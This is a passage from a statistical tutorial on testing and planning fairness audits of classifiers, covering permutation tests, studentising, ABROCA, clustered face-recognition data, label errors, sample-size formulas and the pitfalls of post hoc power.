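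For a typical audit, Pearson's test is a sensible default if all the expected counts are at least 5, and the mid-P test or Boschloo's test if they are not. Fisher's test makes sense where the false-alarm rate must never exceed alpha and the auditor has no software for an unconditional test. The audit plan should also specify which version of the chosen test will be used, because "Fisher's exact test, two-sided" could mean a p-value of either 0.035 or 0.055 in the example.

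## Resampling tests and data that break the standard assumptions

Fisher's exact test uses a formula to find the probability of every possible split of the 22 errors between the groups. A permutation test gets nearly the same answer by shuffling the group labels many times and counting how often each split occurs. It works for any measure the auditor can compute, even if nobody has derived a formula for its probabilities, but it is easy to misapply.

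### Shuffling the group labels

To test the FNR gap in the example audit, the auditor would take these steps:

1. Compute the observed gap, which is 7 points.
2. Pool the 300 truly positive cases and deal out the group labels again at random, 200 for group A and 100 for group B.
3. Recompute the gap with the shuffled labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Count how many of the gaps, including the observed one, are at least 7 points in either direction. Their share of the total is the p-value.

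If the true FNRs are equal, the labels are arbitrary, and the observed gap should look like one of the shuffled gaps. With enough shuffles, the p-value converges to 0.035, the same as in the summed version of Fisher's test, which counts the same splits of the errors. With only 1,000 shuffles, it would typically be off by about 0.006, which could change whether a borderline result is significant.

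### Which null hypothesis the shuffles represent

The auditor above shuffled only the truly positive cases. A general-purpose program may well shuffle everyone tested, so that the same code works for every measure. The shuffled gaps then show what to expect if the two groups were identically distributed in all respects, including their features and their shares of truly positive people. Statisticians call this the strong or sharp null hypothesis. Auditors usually want to test a weak null hypothesis, that the error rates are equal whether or not anything else is. The permutation test keeps the false-alarm rate at or below alpha if the strong hypothesis is true, but not necessarily if only the weak one is.

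*Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* gives an example where the difference matters. The simulated classifier misses 10% of truly positive cases in both groups, so every rejection is a false alarm. Each group has 200 cases, of which 80% are truly positive in group A and 20% in group B. The false-alarm rates come from 10,000 simulated audits at an alpha of 0.05.

| Method | False-alarm rate |
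|---|---|
| Plain permutation test | 12.2% |
| Basic bootstrap | 10.8% |
| Studentised permutation test | 4.9% |

We can derive the first figure from the standard error of the gap. A real sample has about 160 truly positive cases in group A and 40 in group B. Shuffling everyone puts about 100 of these 200 cases in each group.

Real samples: √[0.1 × 0.9 × (1/160 + 1/40)] ≈ 5.3 points

Shuffled samples: √[0.1 × 0.9 × (1/100 + 1/100)] ≈ 4.2 points

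The test rejects if the observed gap is more than 1.96 shuffled standard errors, or about 8.3 points. That is only 1.57 real standard errors, which a normally distributed gap exceeds 11.7% of the time, close to the simulated 12.2%. More data would not help, because the shuffled standard error is 80% of the real one at any sample size. An audit with 20,000 cases per group would raise false alarms about as often.

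When the groups are the same size but differ in their shares of positives, shuffling all cases between the groups always understates the standard error, because an even split of the positives gives the most precise comparison. When the groups differ in size, shuffling can overstate the standard error instead. Suppose group A has 800 cases, group B has 200, and each includes 100 positives. Shuffling would assign about 160 positives to A and 40 to B. This uneven split would overstate the standard error, which would lower the test's false-alarm rate to about 1.4% and reduce its power.

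In the example audit, the distortion is mild. If the auditor shuffled all 2,000 people tested, the false-alarm rate would be about 6.5%, and the p-value would be about 0.020 instead of the 0.028 from Pearson's test.

### Shuffling within a class, or studentising

For a single FNR, the simplest remedy is to shuffle only the truly positive cases, which keeps the number of positives in each group fixed. Each of these cases is either an error or not, so equal error rates imply identical error distributions, and the weak and strong hypotheses are equivalent.

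Measures that use both true classes are harder to test. The auditor can shuffle the positives and the negatives separately, but this guarantees the test's false-alarm rate only if the features within each class have the same distribution in both groups.

Studentising is a more general remedy. The auditor divides the observed gap and each shuffled gap by a standard error estimated from the same data as that gap. For the FNR, this gives the Wald statistic from the previous section, but the auditor compares it with the shuffled values instead of the normal curve. In large samples, the statistic follows the standard normal distribution in both real and shuffled audits, even if the groups have different shares of positives, so the two distributions match again. In small samples, they match only approximately.

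Studentising also helps the auditor identify which group is worse off. An unstudentised test can reject the null hypothesis because the groups differ in how much their results vary, even when the observed gap is in the wrong direction by chance. With studentising, the probability of naming the wrong group is at most about half of alpha.

If there is no formula for the standard error, the auditor can estimate it with the bootstrap, which draws new samples with replacement from each group's own data and measures how much the gap varies among them. Doing this for every shuffle is slow, because 1,000 shuffles with 1,000 bootstrap samples each would require calculating the gap about a million times. The implementation in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* bootstraps only the real data and uses the standard deviation of the shuffled gaps as the standard error for the shuffled data. This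 takes about 2,000 calculations and gives approximately the same estimates.

The bootstrap can also be used as a test on its own. The basic version assumes that resampled gaps vary around the observed gap in the same way that observed gaps vary around the true one. Its false-alarm rate of 10.8% in the simulation is probably due to group B having so few errors, about 4 among 40 positives. When a sample contains only one or two errors, the resampled error rates vary too little. The bootstrap should therefore improve with more data, unlike the plain permutation test.

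### The comparison with FairTest

FairTest, a 2017 tool, checks for associations between a protected attribute and a model's errors using an unstudentised permutation test based on Pearson's correlation coefficient. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* compares this test with a studentised version in two simulations, each with 2,000 cases per data set.

In the first example, the attribute is spread evenly between 0 and 1, like a rescaled age, and the model's error is random noise divided by the square of the attribute. The errors are much larger when the attribute is low, but they are as likely to be positive as negative, so they are uncorrelated with the attribute. FairTest's method still rejected the hypothesis of no correlation in 75% of the simulations, compared with 4.3% for the studentised test.

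The largest errors always occur at the bottom of the age range, where they pull the sample correlation furthest from zero. Shuffling moves many of them to the middle, where they have little effect, so the shuffled correlations are too close to zero for a fair comparison. The example is extreme because the noise is 10,000 times as large at an age of 0.01 as at an age of 1. The 75% therefore illustrates how badly the test can fail but is a poor guide to a typical audit.

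In the second simulation, the attribute and the error are dependent, so a good test should reject the hypothesis that they are independent. The attribute starts at 1 and has a long upper tail, and the largest errors occur near 1. Shuffling moves some of these errors into the tail, which makes the shuffled correlations too large. FairTest's method rejected independence in only 1% of the simulations, and the studentised test rejected it in 5%. Rejecting at random 5% of the time would do as well as the studentised test and better than FairTest's method. Studentising cannot fix the problem because the correlation coefficient is the wrong statistic for detecting this kind of dependence.

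### How the statistic affects power

*FairTree* shows how much the choice of statistic can matter even when the false-alarm rate is acceptable. It simulates an automated essay grader whose scores are too high or too low by a fixed amount for one of two equal groups. It then compares a permutation test on the squared errors with a fluctuation test on the signed errors, which keep the direction of each mistake.

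The fluctuation test sorts the cases by an attribute such as age and keeps a running total of each error's deviation from the average. If the errors are unrelated to age, the total fluctuates but stays fairly close to zero. If the grader is too harsh on younger students, the total moves steadily in one direction and then returns to zero. The test rejects at the 0.05 level if the total's largest distance from zero, suitably scaled, exceeds 1.358. The auditor does not have to divide age into bands.

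Each method checked five attributes at once, only one of which was related to the errors.

| Cases | Shift in the average error | Rejections, permutation test on squared errors | Rejections, fluctuation test on signed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 4.0% | 3.1% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 17.6% | 74.6% |
| 200 | 0.3 | 15.0% | 89.4% |
| 500 | 0.2 | 9.0% | 93.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 7.8% | 97.5% |

With 500 cases and a shift of 0.2, the permutation test rarely rejected, and in 44% of its rejections it picked the wrong attribute. This is mostly because the shift has little effect on the mean squared error. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, a shift of 0.2 raises the mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.29. With 250 cases in each group and one score per case, that increase is just over one standard error. The same shift changes the mean signed error by about 4.5 standard errors.

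This comparison changes both the statistic and the way of calculating the p-value, so it is not evidence against shuffling. A permutation test on signed errors should give much of the same gain. If the grader is merely erratic for one group, however, its signed errors average out and a test on them can miss the problem. *FairTree* therefore runs a second fluctuation test on squared errors, after subtracting any shift that the first test found.

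### ABROCA, the area between two ROC curves

Many classifiers produce a score, and the user chooses a threshold above which a case counts as positive. Lowering the threshold catches more truly positive cases but misclassifies more negative ones. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the FPR for every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

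Two groups can have the same AUC but different curves, if the classifier does better for one group at high thresholds and for the other at low ones. ABROCA (Absolute Between-ROC Area) captures this by adding up the vertical distance between the curves, ignoring which is higher:

ABROCA = ∫ |ROC_A(t) − ROC_B(t)| dt, for t (the FPR) from 0 to 1

ABROCA, the absolute area between two groups' ROC curves, cannot be negative, so sampling noise makes it positive even when the true curves are identical. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated two groups with the same true curve and an AUC of 0.8. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test cases, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. With 100 cases, 97.5% of the values were above about 0.03, so a researcher who treated that range as a confidence interval would wrongly conclude that the groups differed.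 Lum and colleagues found the same problem with the variance between groups.

Interpreting an ABROCA value therefore requires a reference distribution. Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, found that none of the standard distributions tested were a good fit, and proposed generating one by shuffling the group labels. With 1,000 test cases, this method reached 80% power only when the true AUCs differed by 0.1 or more. For a difference of 0.05, even 2,000 cases were not enough. If one group or one outcome made up 90% of the data, power was low even for a difference of 0.1 with 2,000 cases.

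Most of this is due to the sample size. By a standard approximation, a direct test of the difference in AUC would have roughly 90% power to detect a difference of 0.1 with 1,000 balanced cases, and about 67% power to detect a difference of 0.05 with 2,000. A direct test is probably the better choice if one group's curve is higher throughout, but it could miss a difference between curves that cross.

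Borchers's test is also a plain permutation test. The simulations vary the overall share of positives but keep it the same across groups, so they do not cover the case where the plain test for the FNR went wrong. The sampling variance of an AUC also depends on the share of positives, so the false-alarm rate could be wrong here too. Studentising might not fix this, because the argument for it relies on the statistic being roughly normal, and ABROCA is skewed. Until someone checks this, shuffling positives and negatives separately would be sensible when the groups have different shares of positives.

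### Several records from one person

The tests described so far assume that cases are independent. But audits of face recognition often use several images of each person, and medical audits may use several records of each patient. If a system fails on one photograph of someone, it is more likely to fail on another of the same person, so a second photograph adds less information than a photograph of someone new.

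The design effect measures how much this increases the variance of an error rate:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of records per person and ρ is the within-person correlation, which measures how similar one person's results are to each other. Dividing the number of records by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which equals the number of records when ρ is 0 and the number of people when ρ is 1.

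Suppose the 300 positive cases in the example consisted of four images of each of 50 people in group A and 25 people in group B, with a within-person correlation of 0.3. The design effect would be 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, so the groups of 200 and 100 images would be equivalent to about 105 and 53 independent cases. Pearson's statistic would fall from 4.81 to 4.81 / 1.9 = 2.53, and the p-value would rise from 0.028 to 0.11. An auditor who ignored the dependence would have a false-alarm rate of about 15% at a nominal 5%. Taking more photographs of the same people would not help much, because any number of images of the 25 people in group B would be equivalent to at most 25 / 0.3 ≈ 83 independent cases.

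The usual remedy is to resample people instead of images. A bootstrap draws people at random with replacement and includes all the records of each person drawn. A permutation test shuffles the group labels between people, so that each person's records stay together. Neither method requires an estimate of ρ.

Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of False Non Match Rates*, apply the bootstrap to face recognition. A false non-match occurs when a system treats two images of the same person as different people, so the false non-match rate is a kind of false negative rate. The method resamples people along with their race, sex and age, and records the largest change in any category's error rate. It repeats this thousands of times and uses a high percentile of these largest changes as the margin of error. A category counts as different if its rate differs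 from the overall rate by more than this margin.

Schuckers and colleagues applied this to 51,844 comparisons of police mugshots from 13,160 people. The overall false non-match rate was 2.96% and the margin was 0.94 percentage points, so the acceptable range ran from 2.02% to 3.90%. The rates for black people (2.4%) and men (2.5%) were within this range, but the rates for white people (5.3%) and women (5.7%) were above it.

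The method is easy to explain to non-specialists, but it has two drawbacks. First, it uses the 97.5th percentile for a 95% confidence level, when the 95th would be enough because the changes are already absolute values. This makes the test stricter than the stated level, though the 95th percentile's lower margin of 0.82 points would give the same verdicts here. Second, it applies one margin to every category without studentising. The smallest categories vary most and largely determine that margin, so the test can miss a real but moderate difference in a large category.

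The second drawback matters more in a smaller study. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to five commercial systems that compare a selfie with the photo on an identity document. The 3,991 participants tried the systems on their own phones. The margins ranged from 4.5 to 8.2 points. One system wrongly rejected black participants and those with the darkest skin tones more often than its margin allowed, and another wrongly rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often than its margin allowed. Fatima and colleagues call a third system equitable because every group was within 4.5 points of its overall FNR of 10.5%, a standard that a group with an FNR of 14% would have met.

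### Comparisons between different people

Resampling people is more complicated for false matches, where a system treats images of two different people as the same person. Each comparison involves two people, and each person appears in many comparisons. Five images each of 50 people give 30,625 comparisons between different people, but they all depend on the same 50 faces.

*Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (Fogliato, Patil and Perona, 2023) splits the variance of the false match rate into two parts. The first shrinks as the number of pairs of people grows. The second comes from pairs that share a person and shrinks only as the number of people grows. Intervals that ignore the second part are too narrow, and in the paper's simulations they contained the true rate less often as the sample grew.

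A common bootstrap in face recognition draws people at random and uses every comparison involving each of them. This works for false non-matches but underestimates the variance for false matches, because it doesn't resample the people they are compared with. Fogliato and colleagues recommend two alternatives when errors are not too rare. The vertex bootstrap uses only comparisons between people who were both drawn. The double-or-nothing bootstrap randomly gives each person a weight of 0 or 2, then weights each comparison by the product of the two people's weights.

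All of these bootstraps break down when the error rate is close to zero, since a sample without errors produces only resamples without errors. For such cases Fogliato and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a formula that behaves better near zero, with an effective sample size in place of the number of comparisons:

Effective sample size = error rate × (1 − error rate) / estimated variance of the error rate

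The estimated variance must allow for the dependence between images of the same person. On real mugshots, even an interval that used such an estimate sometimes contained the true rate less often than it should. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that images of different people may not have been independent either, for example because the police took them on the same day with the same camera and lighting.

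### Wrong labels and inferred group membership

Errors in the data themselves are a different kind of problem, because they can move the expected gap away from the true one. Suppose the true FNR is 8% in both groups, but 5% of the cases recorded as positive in group B are really negative. If the classifier's FPR is 10%, it will correctly call 90% of those cases negative, and the auditor will count them as false negatives. The measured FNR in group B will then be

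0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 90% = 12.1%

while group A stays at 8%. A lower alpha would make the test reject less often but leave the 4-point bias in place. A larger sample would make things worse, as the test would become almost certain to reject.

Wrong group labels often make the measured gap between groups smaller than the true gap. Suppose the true FNRs are 5% in group A and 12% in group B, but 20% of the people recorded in each group belong to the other. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's errors, the measured FNRs will be 6.4% and 10.6%, and the gap will shrink from 7 points to 4.2. If they are related, the measured gap can be too small or too large. For instance, blurred photographs may make it harder both to infer someone's ethnicity and to recognise their face.

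Auditors often have to infer group membership because nobody recorded it. In its demographic tests of face recognition, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approximates ethnicity by country of birth, which is a poor guide for people from ethnically mixed countries. Fatima and colleagues avoided this problem by asking participants to report their own race and skin tone. When self-reporting is impossible, an auditor can check the group and true-class labels on a random subsample from each group, and use the mistakes to estimate how far off the measured gap is.

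## Power and the number of cases needed

Suppose the true FNRs in the example audit equal the observed rates, 5% in group A and 12% in group B. If many auditors each drew new samples of 200 truly positive cases from group A and 100 from group B, then ran Pearson's test at an alpha of 0.05, only about 58% of them would detect the gap.

We can calculate the power from two standard errors. To be significant, an observed gap must exceed 1.96 times the pooled standard error of 3.19 points, or about 6.3 points. Observed gaps vary around the true gap of 7 points with the unpooled standard error of 3.60 points. The cutoff is therefore about 0.2 standard errors below the true gap, and under a normal approximation 58% of observed gaps exceed it. Exact binomial probabilities give 59%. With the Wald test, the cutoff rises to about 7.05 points and the power falls to 49%.

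### The sample-size formula

An auditor who can still choose the sample size works backwards from the power. If the true gap is exactly at the cutoff of 1.96 standard errors, half of the observed gaps will fall short of it and the power is 50%. For 80% power, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, because 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. In general,

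gap = (z_alpha + z_power) × standard error

For a two-sided test, z_alpha is 1.96 at an alpha of 0.05 and 2.58 at 0.01. The value of z_power is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%. With N cases in each group, the standard error of the gap is

√{[p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / N}

Putting this into the first equation and solving for N gives the usual normal-approximation formula:

N = (z_alpha + z_power)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / gap²

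For the example, N = 2.80² × (0.0475 + 0.1056) / 0.07² ≈ 245 truly positive cases per group. A slightly longer formula, which uses the pooled variance for the cutoff as Pearson's test does, gives 248.

Each part of the formula has a different effect on the cost of an audit:

- **Alpha.** Lowering it from 0.05 to 0.01 raises N by 49%.
- **Power.** Raising it from 80% to 90% halves the risk of a miss and raises N by 34%.
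- **Gap.** N depends on the square of the gap, so small gaps are very expensive. Detecting the difference between 5% and 8.5%, half the original gap, takes 803 cases per group. Detecting the difference between 5% and 6% takes about 8,200.
- **Variance.** The variance of a single case, p(1 − p), is largest when the error rate is 50%. A 7-point gap between rates of 45% and 52% takes 796 cases per group, more than three times as many as the same gap between 5% and 12%.

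### The arcsine formula

In the normal formula, the variance changes with the error rates. A common alternative avoids this by transforming each rate p into arcsin(√p), an angle in radians. For a group of N cases, the variance of this angle is approximately 1/(4N), whatever the error rate. The difference between two groups' angles then has a standard error of √(1/(2N)), and the same reasoning as before gives

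N = (z_alpha + z_power)² / {2 × [arcsin(√p_A) − arcsin(√p_B)]²}

The angles for 5% and 12% are 0.2255 and 0.3537, a difference of 0.1282. These are the resulting numbers of truly positive cases per group for a two-sided test:

| Alpha | 80% power | 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 188 | 260 |
| 0.05 | 239 | 320 |
| 0.01 | 355 | 452 |

For 80% power at an alpha of 0.05, the result is within 4% of those from the other two formulas, a small difference compared with the uncertainty about the true rates. These formulas are for tests like Pearson's. Fisher's exact test would need more cases.

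Ivrissimtzis and colleagues use the arcsine formula but wrongly say that a one-sided test, rather than a two-sided test, requires replacing alpha with alpha/2. Their tabulated sample sizes correspond to a one-sided test at 0.05 with 90% power, which would need 260 cases per group in the example. An auditor who used that size for a two-sided test would collect 19% fewer cases than the 320 required.

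### From positive cases to people

These numbers include only truly positive cases. In the imagined audit from the first section, 20% of group A and 10% of group B were truly positive, so to get 239 positive cases per group, the auditor would need to test about 1,195 people from A and 2,390 from B.

The auditor also has to allow for unusable records. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, suggest dividing the required number by the share of records expected to be complete. If 5% will lack a true label or a prediction, a required number of 239 rises to 252. Missing group membership can exclude many more records, as it did for the comparison by race in the insurance audit.

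Singh and colleagues include the frequency of each class in the variance, so the formula gives the number of people directly. The table shows these variances and the sample sizes for an example that compares white and Black people in US census data. The model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The selection rate, s, is the share of people the model classifies as positive, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of negative classifications that are correct.

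| Measure | Variance per person sampled | Gap in the census data | People needed, both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | s(1 − s) | 9 points | 855 |
| FNR or true positive rate | FNR(1 − FNR) / prevalence | 11 points | 1,379 |
| FPR or true negative rate | FPR(1 − FPR) / (1 − prevalence) | 3 points | 6,540 |
| PPV | PPV(1 − PPV) / s | 6 points | 4,364 |
| NPV | NPV(1 − NPV) / (1 − s) | 0.3 points | 846,671 |

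The true positive rate was 79% for white people and 68% for Black people. This gap is larger than the gap in selection rates, but detecting it takes about 1.6 times as many people, because only people who actually earn more than $50,000 count towards the true positive rate. If an auditor planned the sample for selection rates, a test of the true positive rate on the same sample would be underpowered.

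The tutorial's printed formulas for PPV and NPV have the true positive and true negative rates in the numerator. The table above corrects this apparent error, but the last two sample sizes could be wrong if the calculation used the printed formulas.

The tutorial tests the one-sided null hypothesis that the gap is no larger than some tolerance (zero in this example), but its formula uses the two-sided critical value for alpha, 1.96, instead of 1.64. This makes every sample size about 27% larger than necessary. With 1.64, the number of people needed for the true positive rate would fall from 1,379 to about 1,086. An auditor running a two-sided test can use the published figures unchanged.

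### Dividing the sample between the groups

Singh and colleagues show that the total number of cases needed is smallest when each group's share of the sample is proportional to its standard deviation, the square root of the variance in the table. This approach, which survey statisticians call Neyman allocation, takes more cases from groups where the measure is harder to estimate. Auditors often aim for groups of equal size instead, which can require more cases in total.

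Among truly positive cases in the example, the standard deviations are √0.0475 = 0.218 for group A and √0.1056 = 0.325 for group B, so the required total is smallest when 60% of the cases come from B. The normal formula then gives a total of 472 positive cases for 80% power. Equal groups need only slightly more, 490, but the original two-to-one split in favour of group A needs 622, about a quarter of them unnecessary with the best split.

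The best split of people differs from the best split of positive cases because group B has half as many positives per person tested, which raises its variance per person. Drawing about 68% of the people tested from group B minimizes the total, at 3,676 people compared with 4,144 for equal groups.

The reduction in sample size is larger compared with a simple random sample of the population. Black people made up only 7% of the census data, while Neyman allocation for the selection rate would make them about half of the sample. With simple random sampling, the auditor would need about 3,350 people instead of 855, because nearly everyone sampled would be white, leaving the estimate for Black people imprecise.

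Neyman allocation minimises the unpooled standard error, so it suits the Wald test but not necessarily Pearson's. This table shows the approximate power for different splits of the 300 positive cases in the example:

| Cases from A and B | Pearson's test | Wald test |
|---|---|---|
| 200 and 100 | 58% | 49% |
| 150 and 150 | 59% | 59% |
| 120 and 180 (Neyman) | 54% | 61% |

Pearson's test loses power with the Neyman split, the theoretical optimum, because taking more cases from the group with the higher error rate raises the pooled rate and therefore the cutoff. Equal groups are safer than the Neyman split for an auditor using Pearson's test, and they don't require the auditor to guess correctly which group has the higher rate.

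### The rates used for planning are guesses

All these formulas require the true error rates, which the audit is meant to estimate. Singh and colleagues suggest estimating them beforehand from the model's training data, an earlier audit or a small pilot study, and treating the resulting sample size as a rough approximation. A pilot can bias the estimated gap if its results determine how the auditor collects the main sample. Singh and colleagues recommend pooling the pilot and main estimates to avoid this.

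Small mistakes in these guesses have a large effect on power. Suppose the auditor plans for rates of 5% and 12% and collects 239 positive cases per group, but the true rates are 6% and 11%. The power is then only about 50%, and the auditor would need 484 cases per group to restore it to 80%.

If the true gap is larger than planned, power rises, but by less than it falls when the gap is smaller by the same amount. With true rates of 4% and 13%, the same sample would have about 95% power. An auditor who considered gaps of 5 and 9 points equally likely should expect power of about 72%, even though the average gap is the 7 points in the plan.

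*Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) applies this idea to medical models that estimate a patient's risk. It represents a model's performance by a distribution of plausible values and draws 10,000 sets of values from it. One of its targets is 90% assurance that the strategy that looks best in the sample is also the best in the population. An auditor could similarly draw pairs of error rates and choose an N that gives acceptable power on average. A simpler approach is to plan for the smallest gap that would matter in practice, which requires a judgement about harm but not a forecast of what the audit will find.

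### Sample sizes for clinical prediction models

Much of the recent guidance on sample sizes comes from medicine. It mostly aims for a precise estimate instead of a powerful test. Whittle and her co-workers give formulas for choosing the number of patients so that the 95% confidence interval for each measure has a chosen width. For the sensitivity (one minus the FNR), the formula in Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, is

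Patients = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (SE² × prevalence), where SE = width / (2 × 1.96)

They generally suggest a width of 0.1 (10 percentage points) or less. Their example is a planned evaluation of a model that predicts which patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate. At one risk threshold, the expected sensitivity is 86.7%, and a width of 10 points requires 413 patients, 178 of whom deteriorate. A width of 8 points requires 644 patients.

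The formulas are for a whole population, but an auditor can apply them to each group. In our example, a confidence interval 10 points wide requires 73 positive cases in group A and 163 in group B. The standard error of the gap would then be 3.6 points, the same as in the original audit. Although each group's estimate would be fairly precise, a Wald test would have only 49% power to detect a gap of 7 points.

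For 80% power at an alpha of 0.05, the intervals need to be narrower. If both groups' intervals have the same width, it should be about equal to the gap that the auditor wants to detect:

Width = 2 × 1.96 × gap / (2.80 × √2) ≈ 0.99 × gap

To detect a 7-point gap, each group's interval should be about 7 points wide. This takes roughly 150 positive cases from group A and 330 from group B.

The width formula can also give a sample that is far too small when errors are rare. At a lower risk threshold, the COVID-19 model has an expected sensitivity of 98.8%, and Whittle and colleagues calculate that 42 patients, including 19 who deteriorate, would be enough. About four in five such samples would contain no missed cases, and the usual interval would then have a width of zero. Whittle and colleagues note that other measures will normally require a much larger sample, but that would not help an auditor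 interested only in the FNR.

An older rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it. In their 2024 guidance, Riley, Snell and colleagues reject this as a general standard because precision also depends on the model and the population. For the COVID-19 model, they calculate that 949 patients are needed, of whom 408 deteriorate. The calibration slope, which measures how well predicted risks match observed ones across their range, requires the largest sample. In our example, applying the rule of thumb with 100 positive cases in each group would give only about 43% power to detect the gap.

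Some newer guidance addresses fairness directly, but it covers developing models, not testing them. In *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) calculate how uncertain each patient's predicted risk would be with a given amount of training data. In a model of acute kidney injury that includes ethnicity and uses 795 patients, the average 95% uncertainty interval is 13 percentage points wide for white patients and 35 for Asian patients. White patients make up 72% of the hospital data and Asian patients 2%, so the overall average of 17 points doesn't show the greater uncertainty for Asian patients.

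When the model leaves out ethnicity and is trained on 511 patients, the average width is 17 points for both groups. This width reflects only the uncertainty from having limited training data. The predictions could still be less accurate for one group, since a model without ethnicity could be wrong in the same direction for every Asian patient. An auditor would still have to compare the groups' error rates on separate test cases.

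*A general sample size framework for developing or updating* (2026), a proposal for clinical prediction models, also includes fairness among the aims that can determine the sample size. However, according to *Importance of sample size on the quality and utility*, most studies of clinical AI give no reason for their sample size.

### The smallest detectable gap

Many auditors have to use existing data, so N is fixed. They can turn the formula around and calculate the smallest true gap that the test would detect with the desired power:

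Smallest detectable gap = (z_alpha + z_power) × standard error

The standard error depends on the unknown rates, so the auditor has to assume a rate for one group and try different values for the other. With 200 positive cases in group A, 100 in group B, and a true FNR of 5% in group A, Pearson's test has 80% power only if group B's FNR is about 15% or higher, so the smallest detectable gap is about 10 points. An auditor who reports this number alongside a non-significant result shows readers how large a gap the audit could easily have missed.

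*Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) compares the performance of models that read heart ultrasounds. The groups other than white patients were too small for significant results, and the study calls its findings exploratory. In studies like this, reporting the smallest detectable gap would show whether the study had enough data to detect even a very large difference.

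Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, calculate this number for 15 patient attributes, such as age, income and housing, in simulated data on 16 diseases. They measure disparity by the largest gap between any two groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate. For age, the average observed gap was 11 points and was not significant for any disease. But the smallest age group had only about 30 positive cases, and the smallest detectable gap was 33 points, so the audit could not have shown that the model treated age groups equally.

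The observed gaps were below the smallest detectable gap for 12 of the 15 attributes, and Roy and colleagues treat all 12 as underpowered. But seven of those 12 had significant gaps in all 16 diseases, so the calculation must be too pessimistic for the tests they ran. It assumes that both groups are the size of the smallest one and that the gap is in the true positive rate. The largest gap could be between two bigger groups, or in the false positive rate, for which there were more cases. The tests also pooled three simulated cohorts. A smallest detectable gap is informative only if it is calculated for the same measure, groups and data as the test.

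Another useful check is whether a paper's smallest detectable gap is consistent with its reported power. For groups of 2,000 patients, another table in the same paper lists a smallest detectable gap of 3.2 points but a power of only 26% for a gap of 5 points. These can't both be right if "detectable" means 80% power. Perhaps one column counts all patients and the other only the positive ones.

### Power calculated after the result

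Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, call it "fundamentally flawed" to interpret a non-significant result by calculating the test's power as if the observed gap were the true one. For example, an auditor who finds that this "observed power" is low may conclude that the gap is probably real and that the sample was just too small to confirm it.

The problem is that the observed power contains no new information. As University of Virginia Library's *Post Hoc Power Calculations Are Not Useful* explains, the p-value completely determines it. For a two-sided z-test at an alpha of 0.05, the correspondence is as follows:

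| p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% |
| 0.20 | 25% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.028 | 59% |
| 0.005 | 80% |

Every non-significant result has an observed power below about 50%, so an auditor could always blame the sample size. The table also shows why the 58% at the start of this section adds no information about the original audit beyond its p-value of 0.028. The 58% is useful for planning another audit of the same size, if there is some reason to believe the true rates are 5% and 12%.

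Roy and colleagues make a version of this mistake when they call an attribute underpowered because its observed gap is below the smallest detectable gap. This is equivalent to saying that its observed power is below 80%. In the table above, that includes any result with a p-value greater than 0.005, even if it is significant.

Calculating power after the data are collected is valid if the assumed gap is not taken from those data. The insurance audit's power of 0.51 was for a gap of 5 points, regardless of the gap observed in the sample. A confidence interval gives much the same information more directly.

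*The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) agrees that the observed power of a single test is often uninformative, unless it is extremely high. It reasonably objects to people citing the 2001 article against every calculation that uses observed effect sizes. The average observed power of many tests could show, for example, whether studies in a field report more significant results than their power would allow, but it doesn't help an auditor with only one test.

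### Why significant gaps from weak tests are too large

Low power also distorts significant results. In an audit with 200 positive cases in one group and 100 in the other, an observed gap usually has to be at least 5 to 7 points to be significant. If the true gap is 3 points, it will be significant only when chance makes it look about twice as large or more. People who pay attention only to significant results will therefore overestimate the gaps.

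The table uses exact binomial probabilities to show how large this effect is for Pearson's test in the example. The third column gives the average regardless of the gap's direction.

| True FNRs in A and B | Power | Average significant gap | Average divided by true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 6% | 7% | 6.6 points | 6.6 |
| 5% and 8% | 19% | 7.5 points | 2.5 |
| 5% and 12% | 59% | 9.3 points | 1.3 |

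The average significant gap changes much less than the true gap does. An auditor who sees a significant gap of 7 points can't tell from the audit alone whether it is about right or several times too large.

Gelman and Carlin (2014) call the last column the exaggeration ratio, or type M (magnitude) error. They also define a type S (sign) error, which is a significant estimate in the wrong direction. With true rates of 5% and 6%, about 11% of the significant results would wrongly show a higher FNR for group A. With rates of 5% and 8%, fewer than 1% would.

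Gelman and Carlin recommend making these calculations after collecting the data as well as before, though they acknowledge that it is hard to find a plausible true effect from outside information. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, notes that Gelman has since described the calculations as mainly rhetorical and not a method he would use in practice. Lakens found this surprising because the original article recommended them firmly. The calculations are still a good way to show why a significant gap from a small audit deserves caution, but they can't correct a particular estimate, because the exaggeration ratio depends on the true gap that the auditor assumes.

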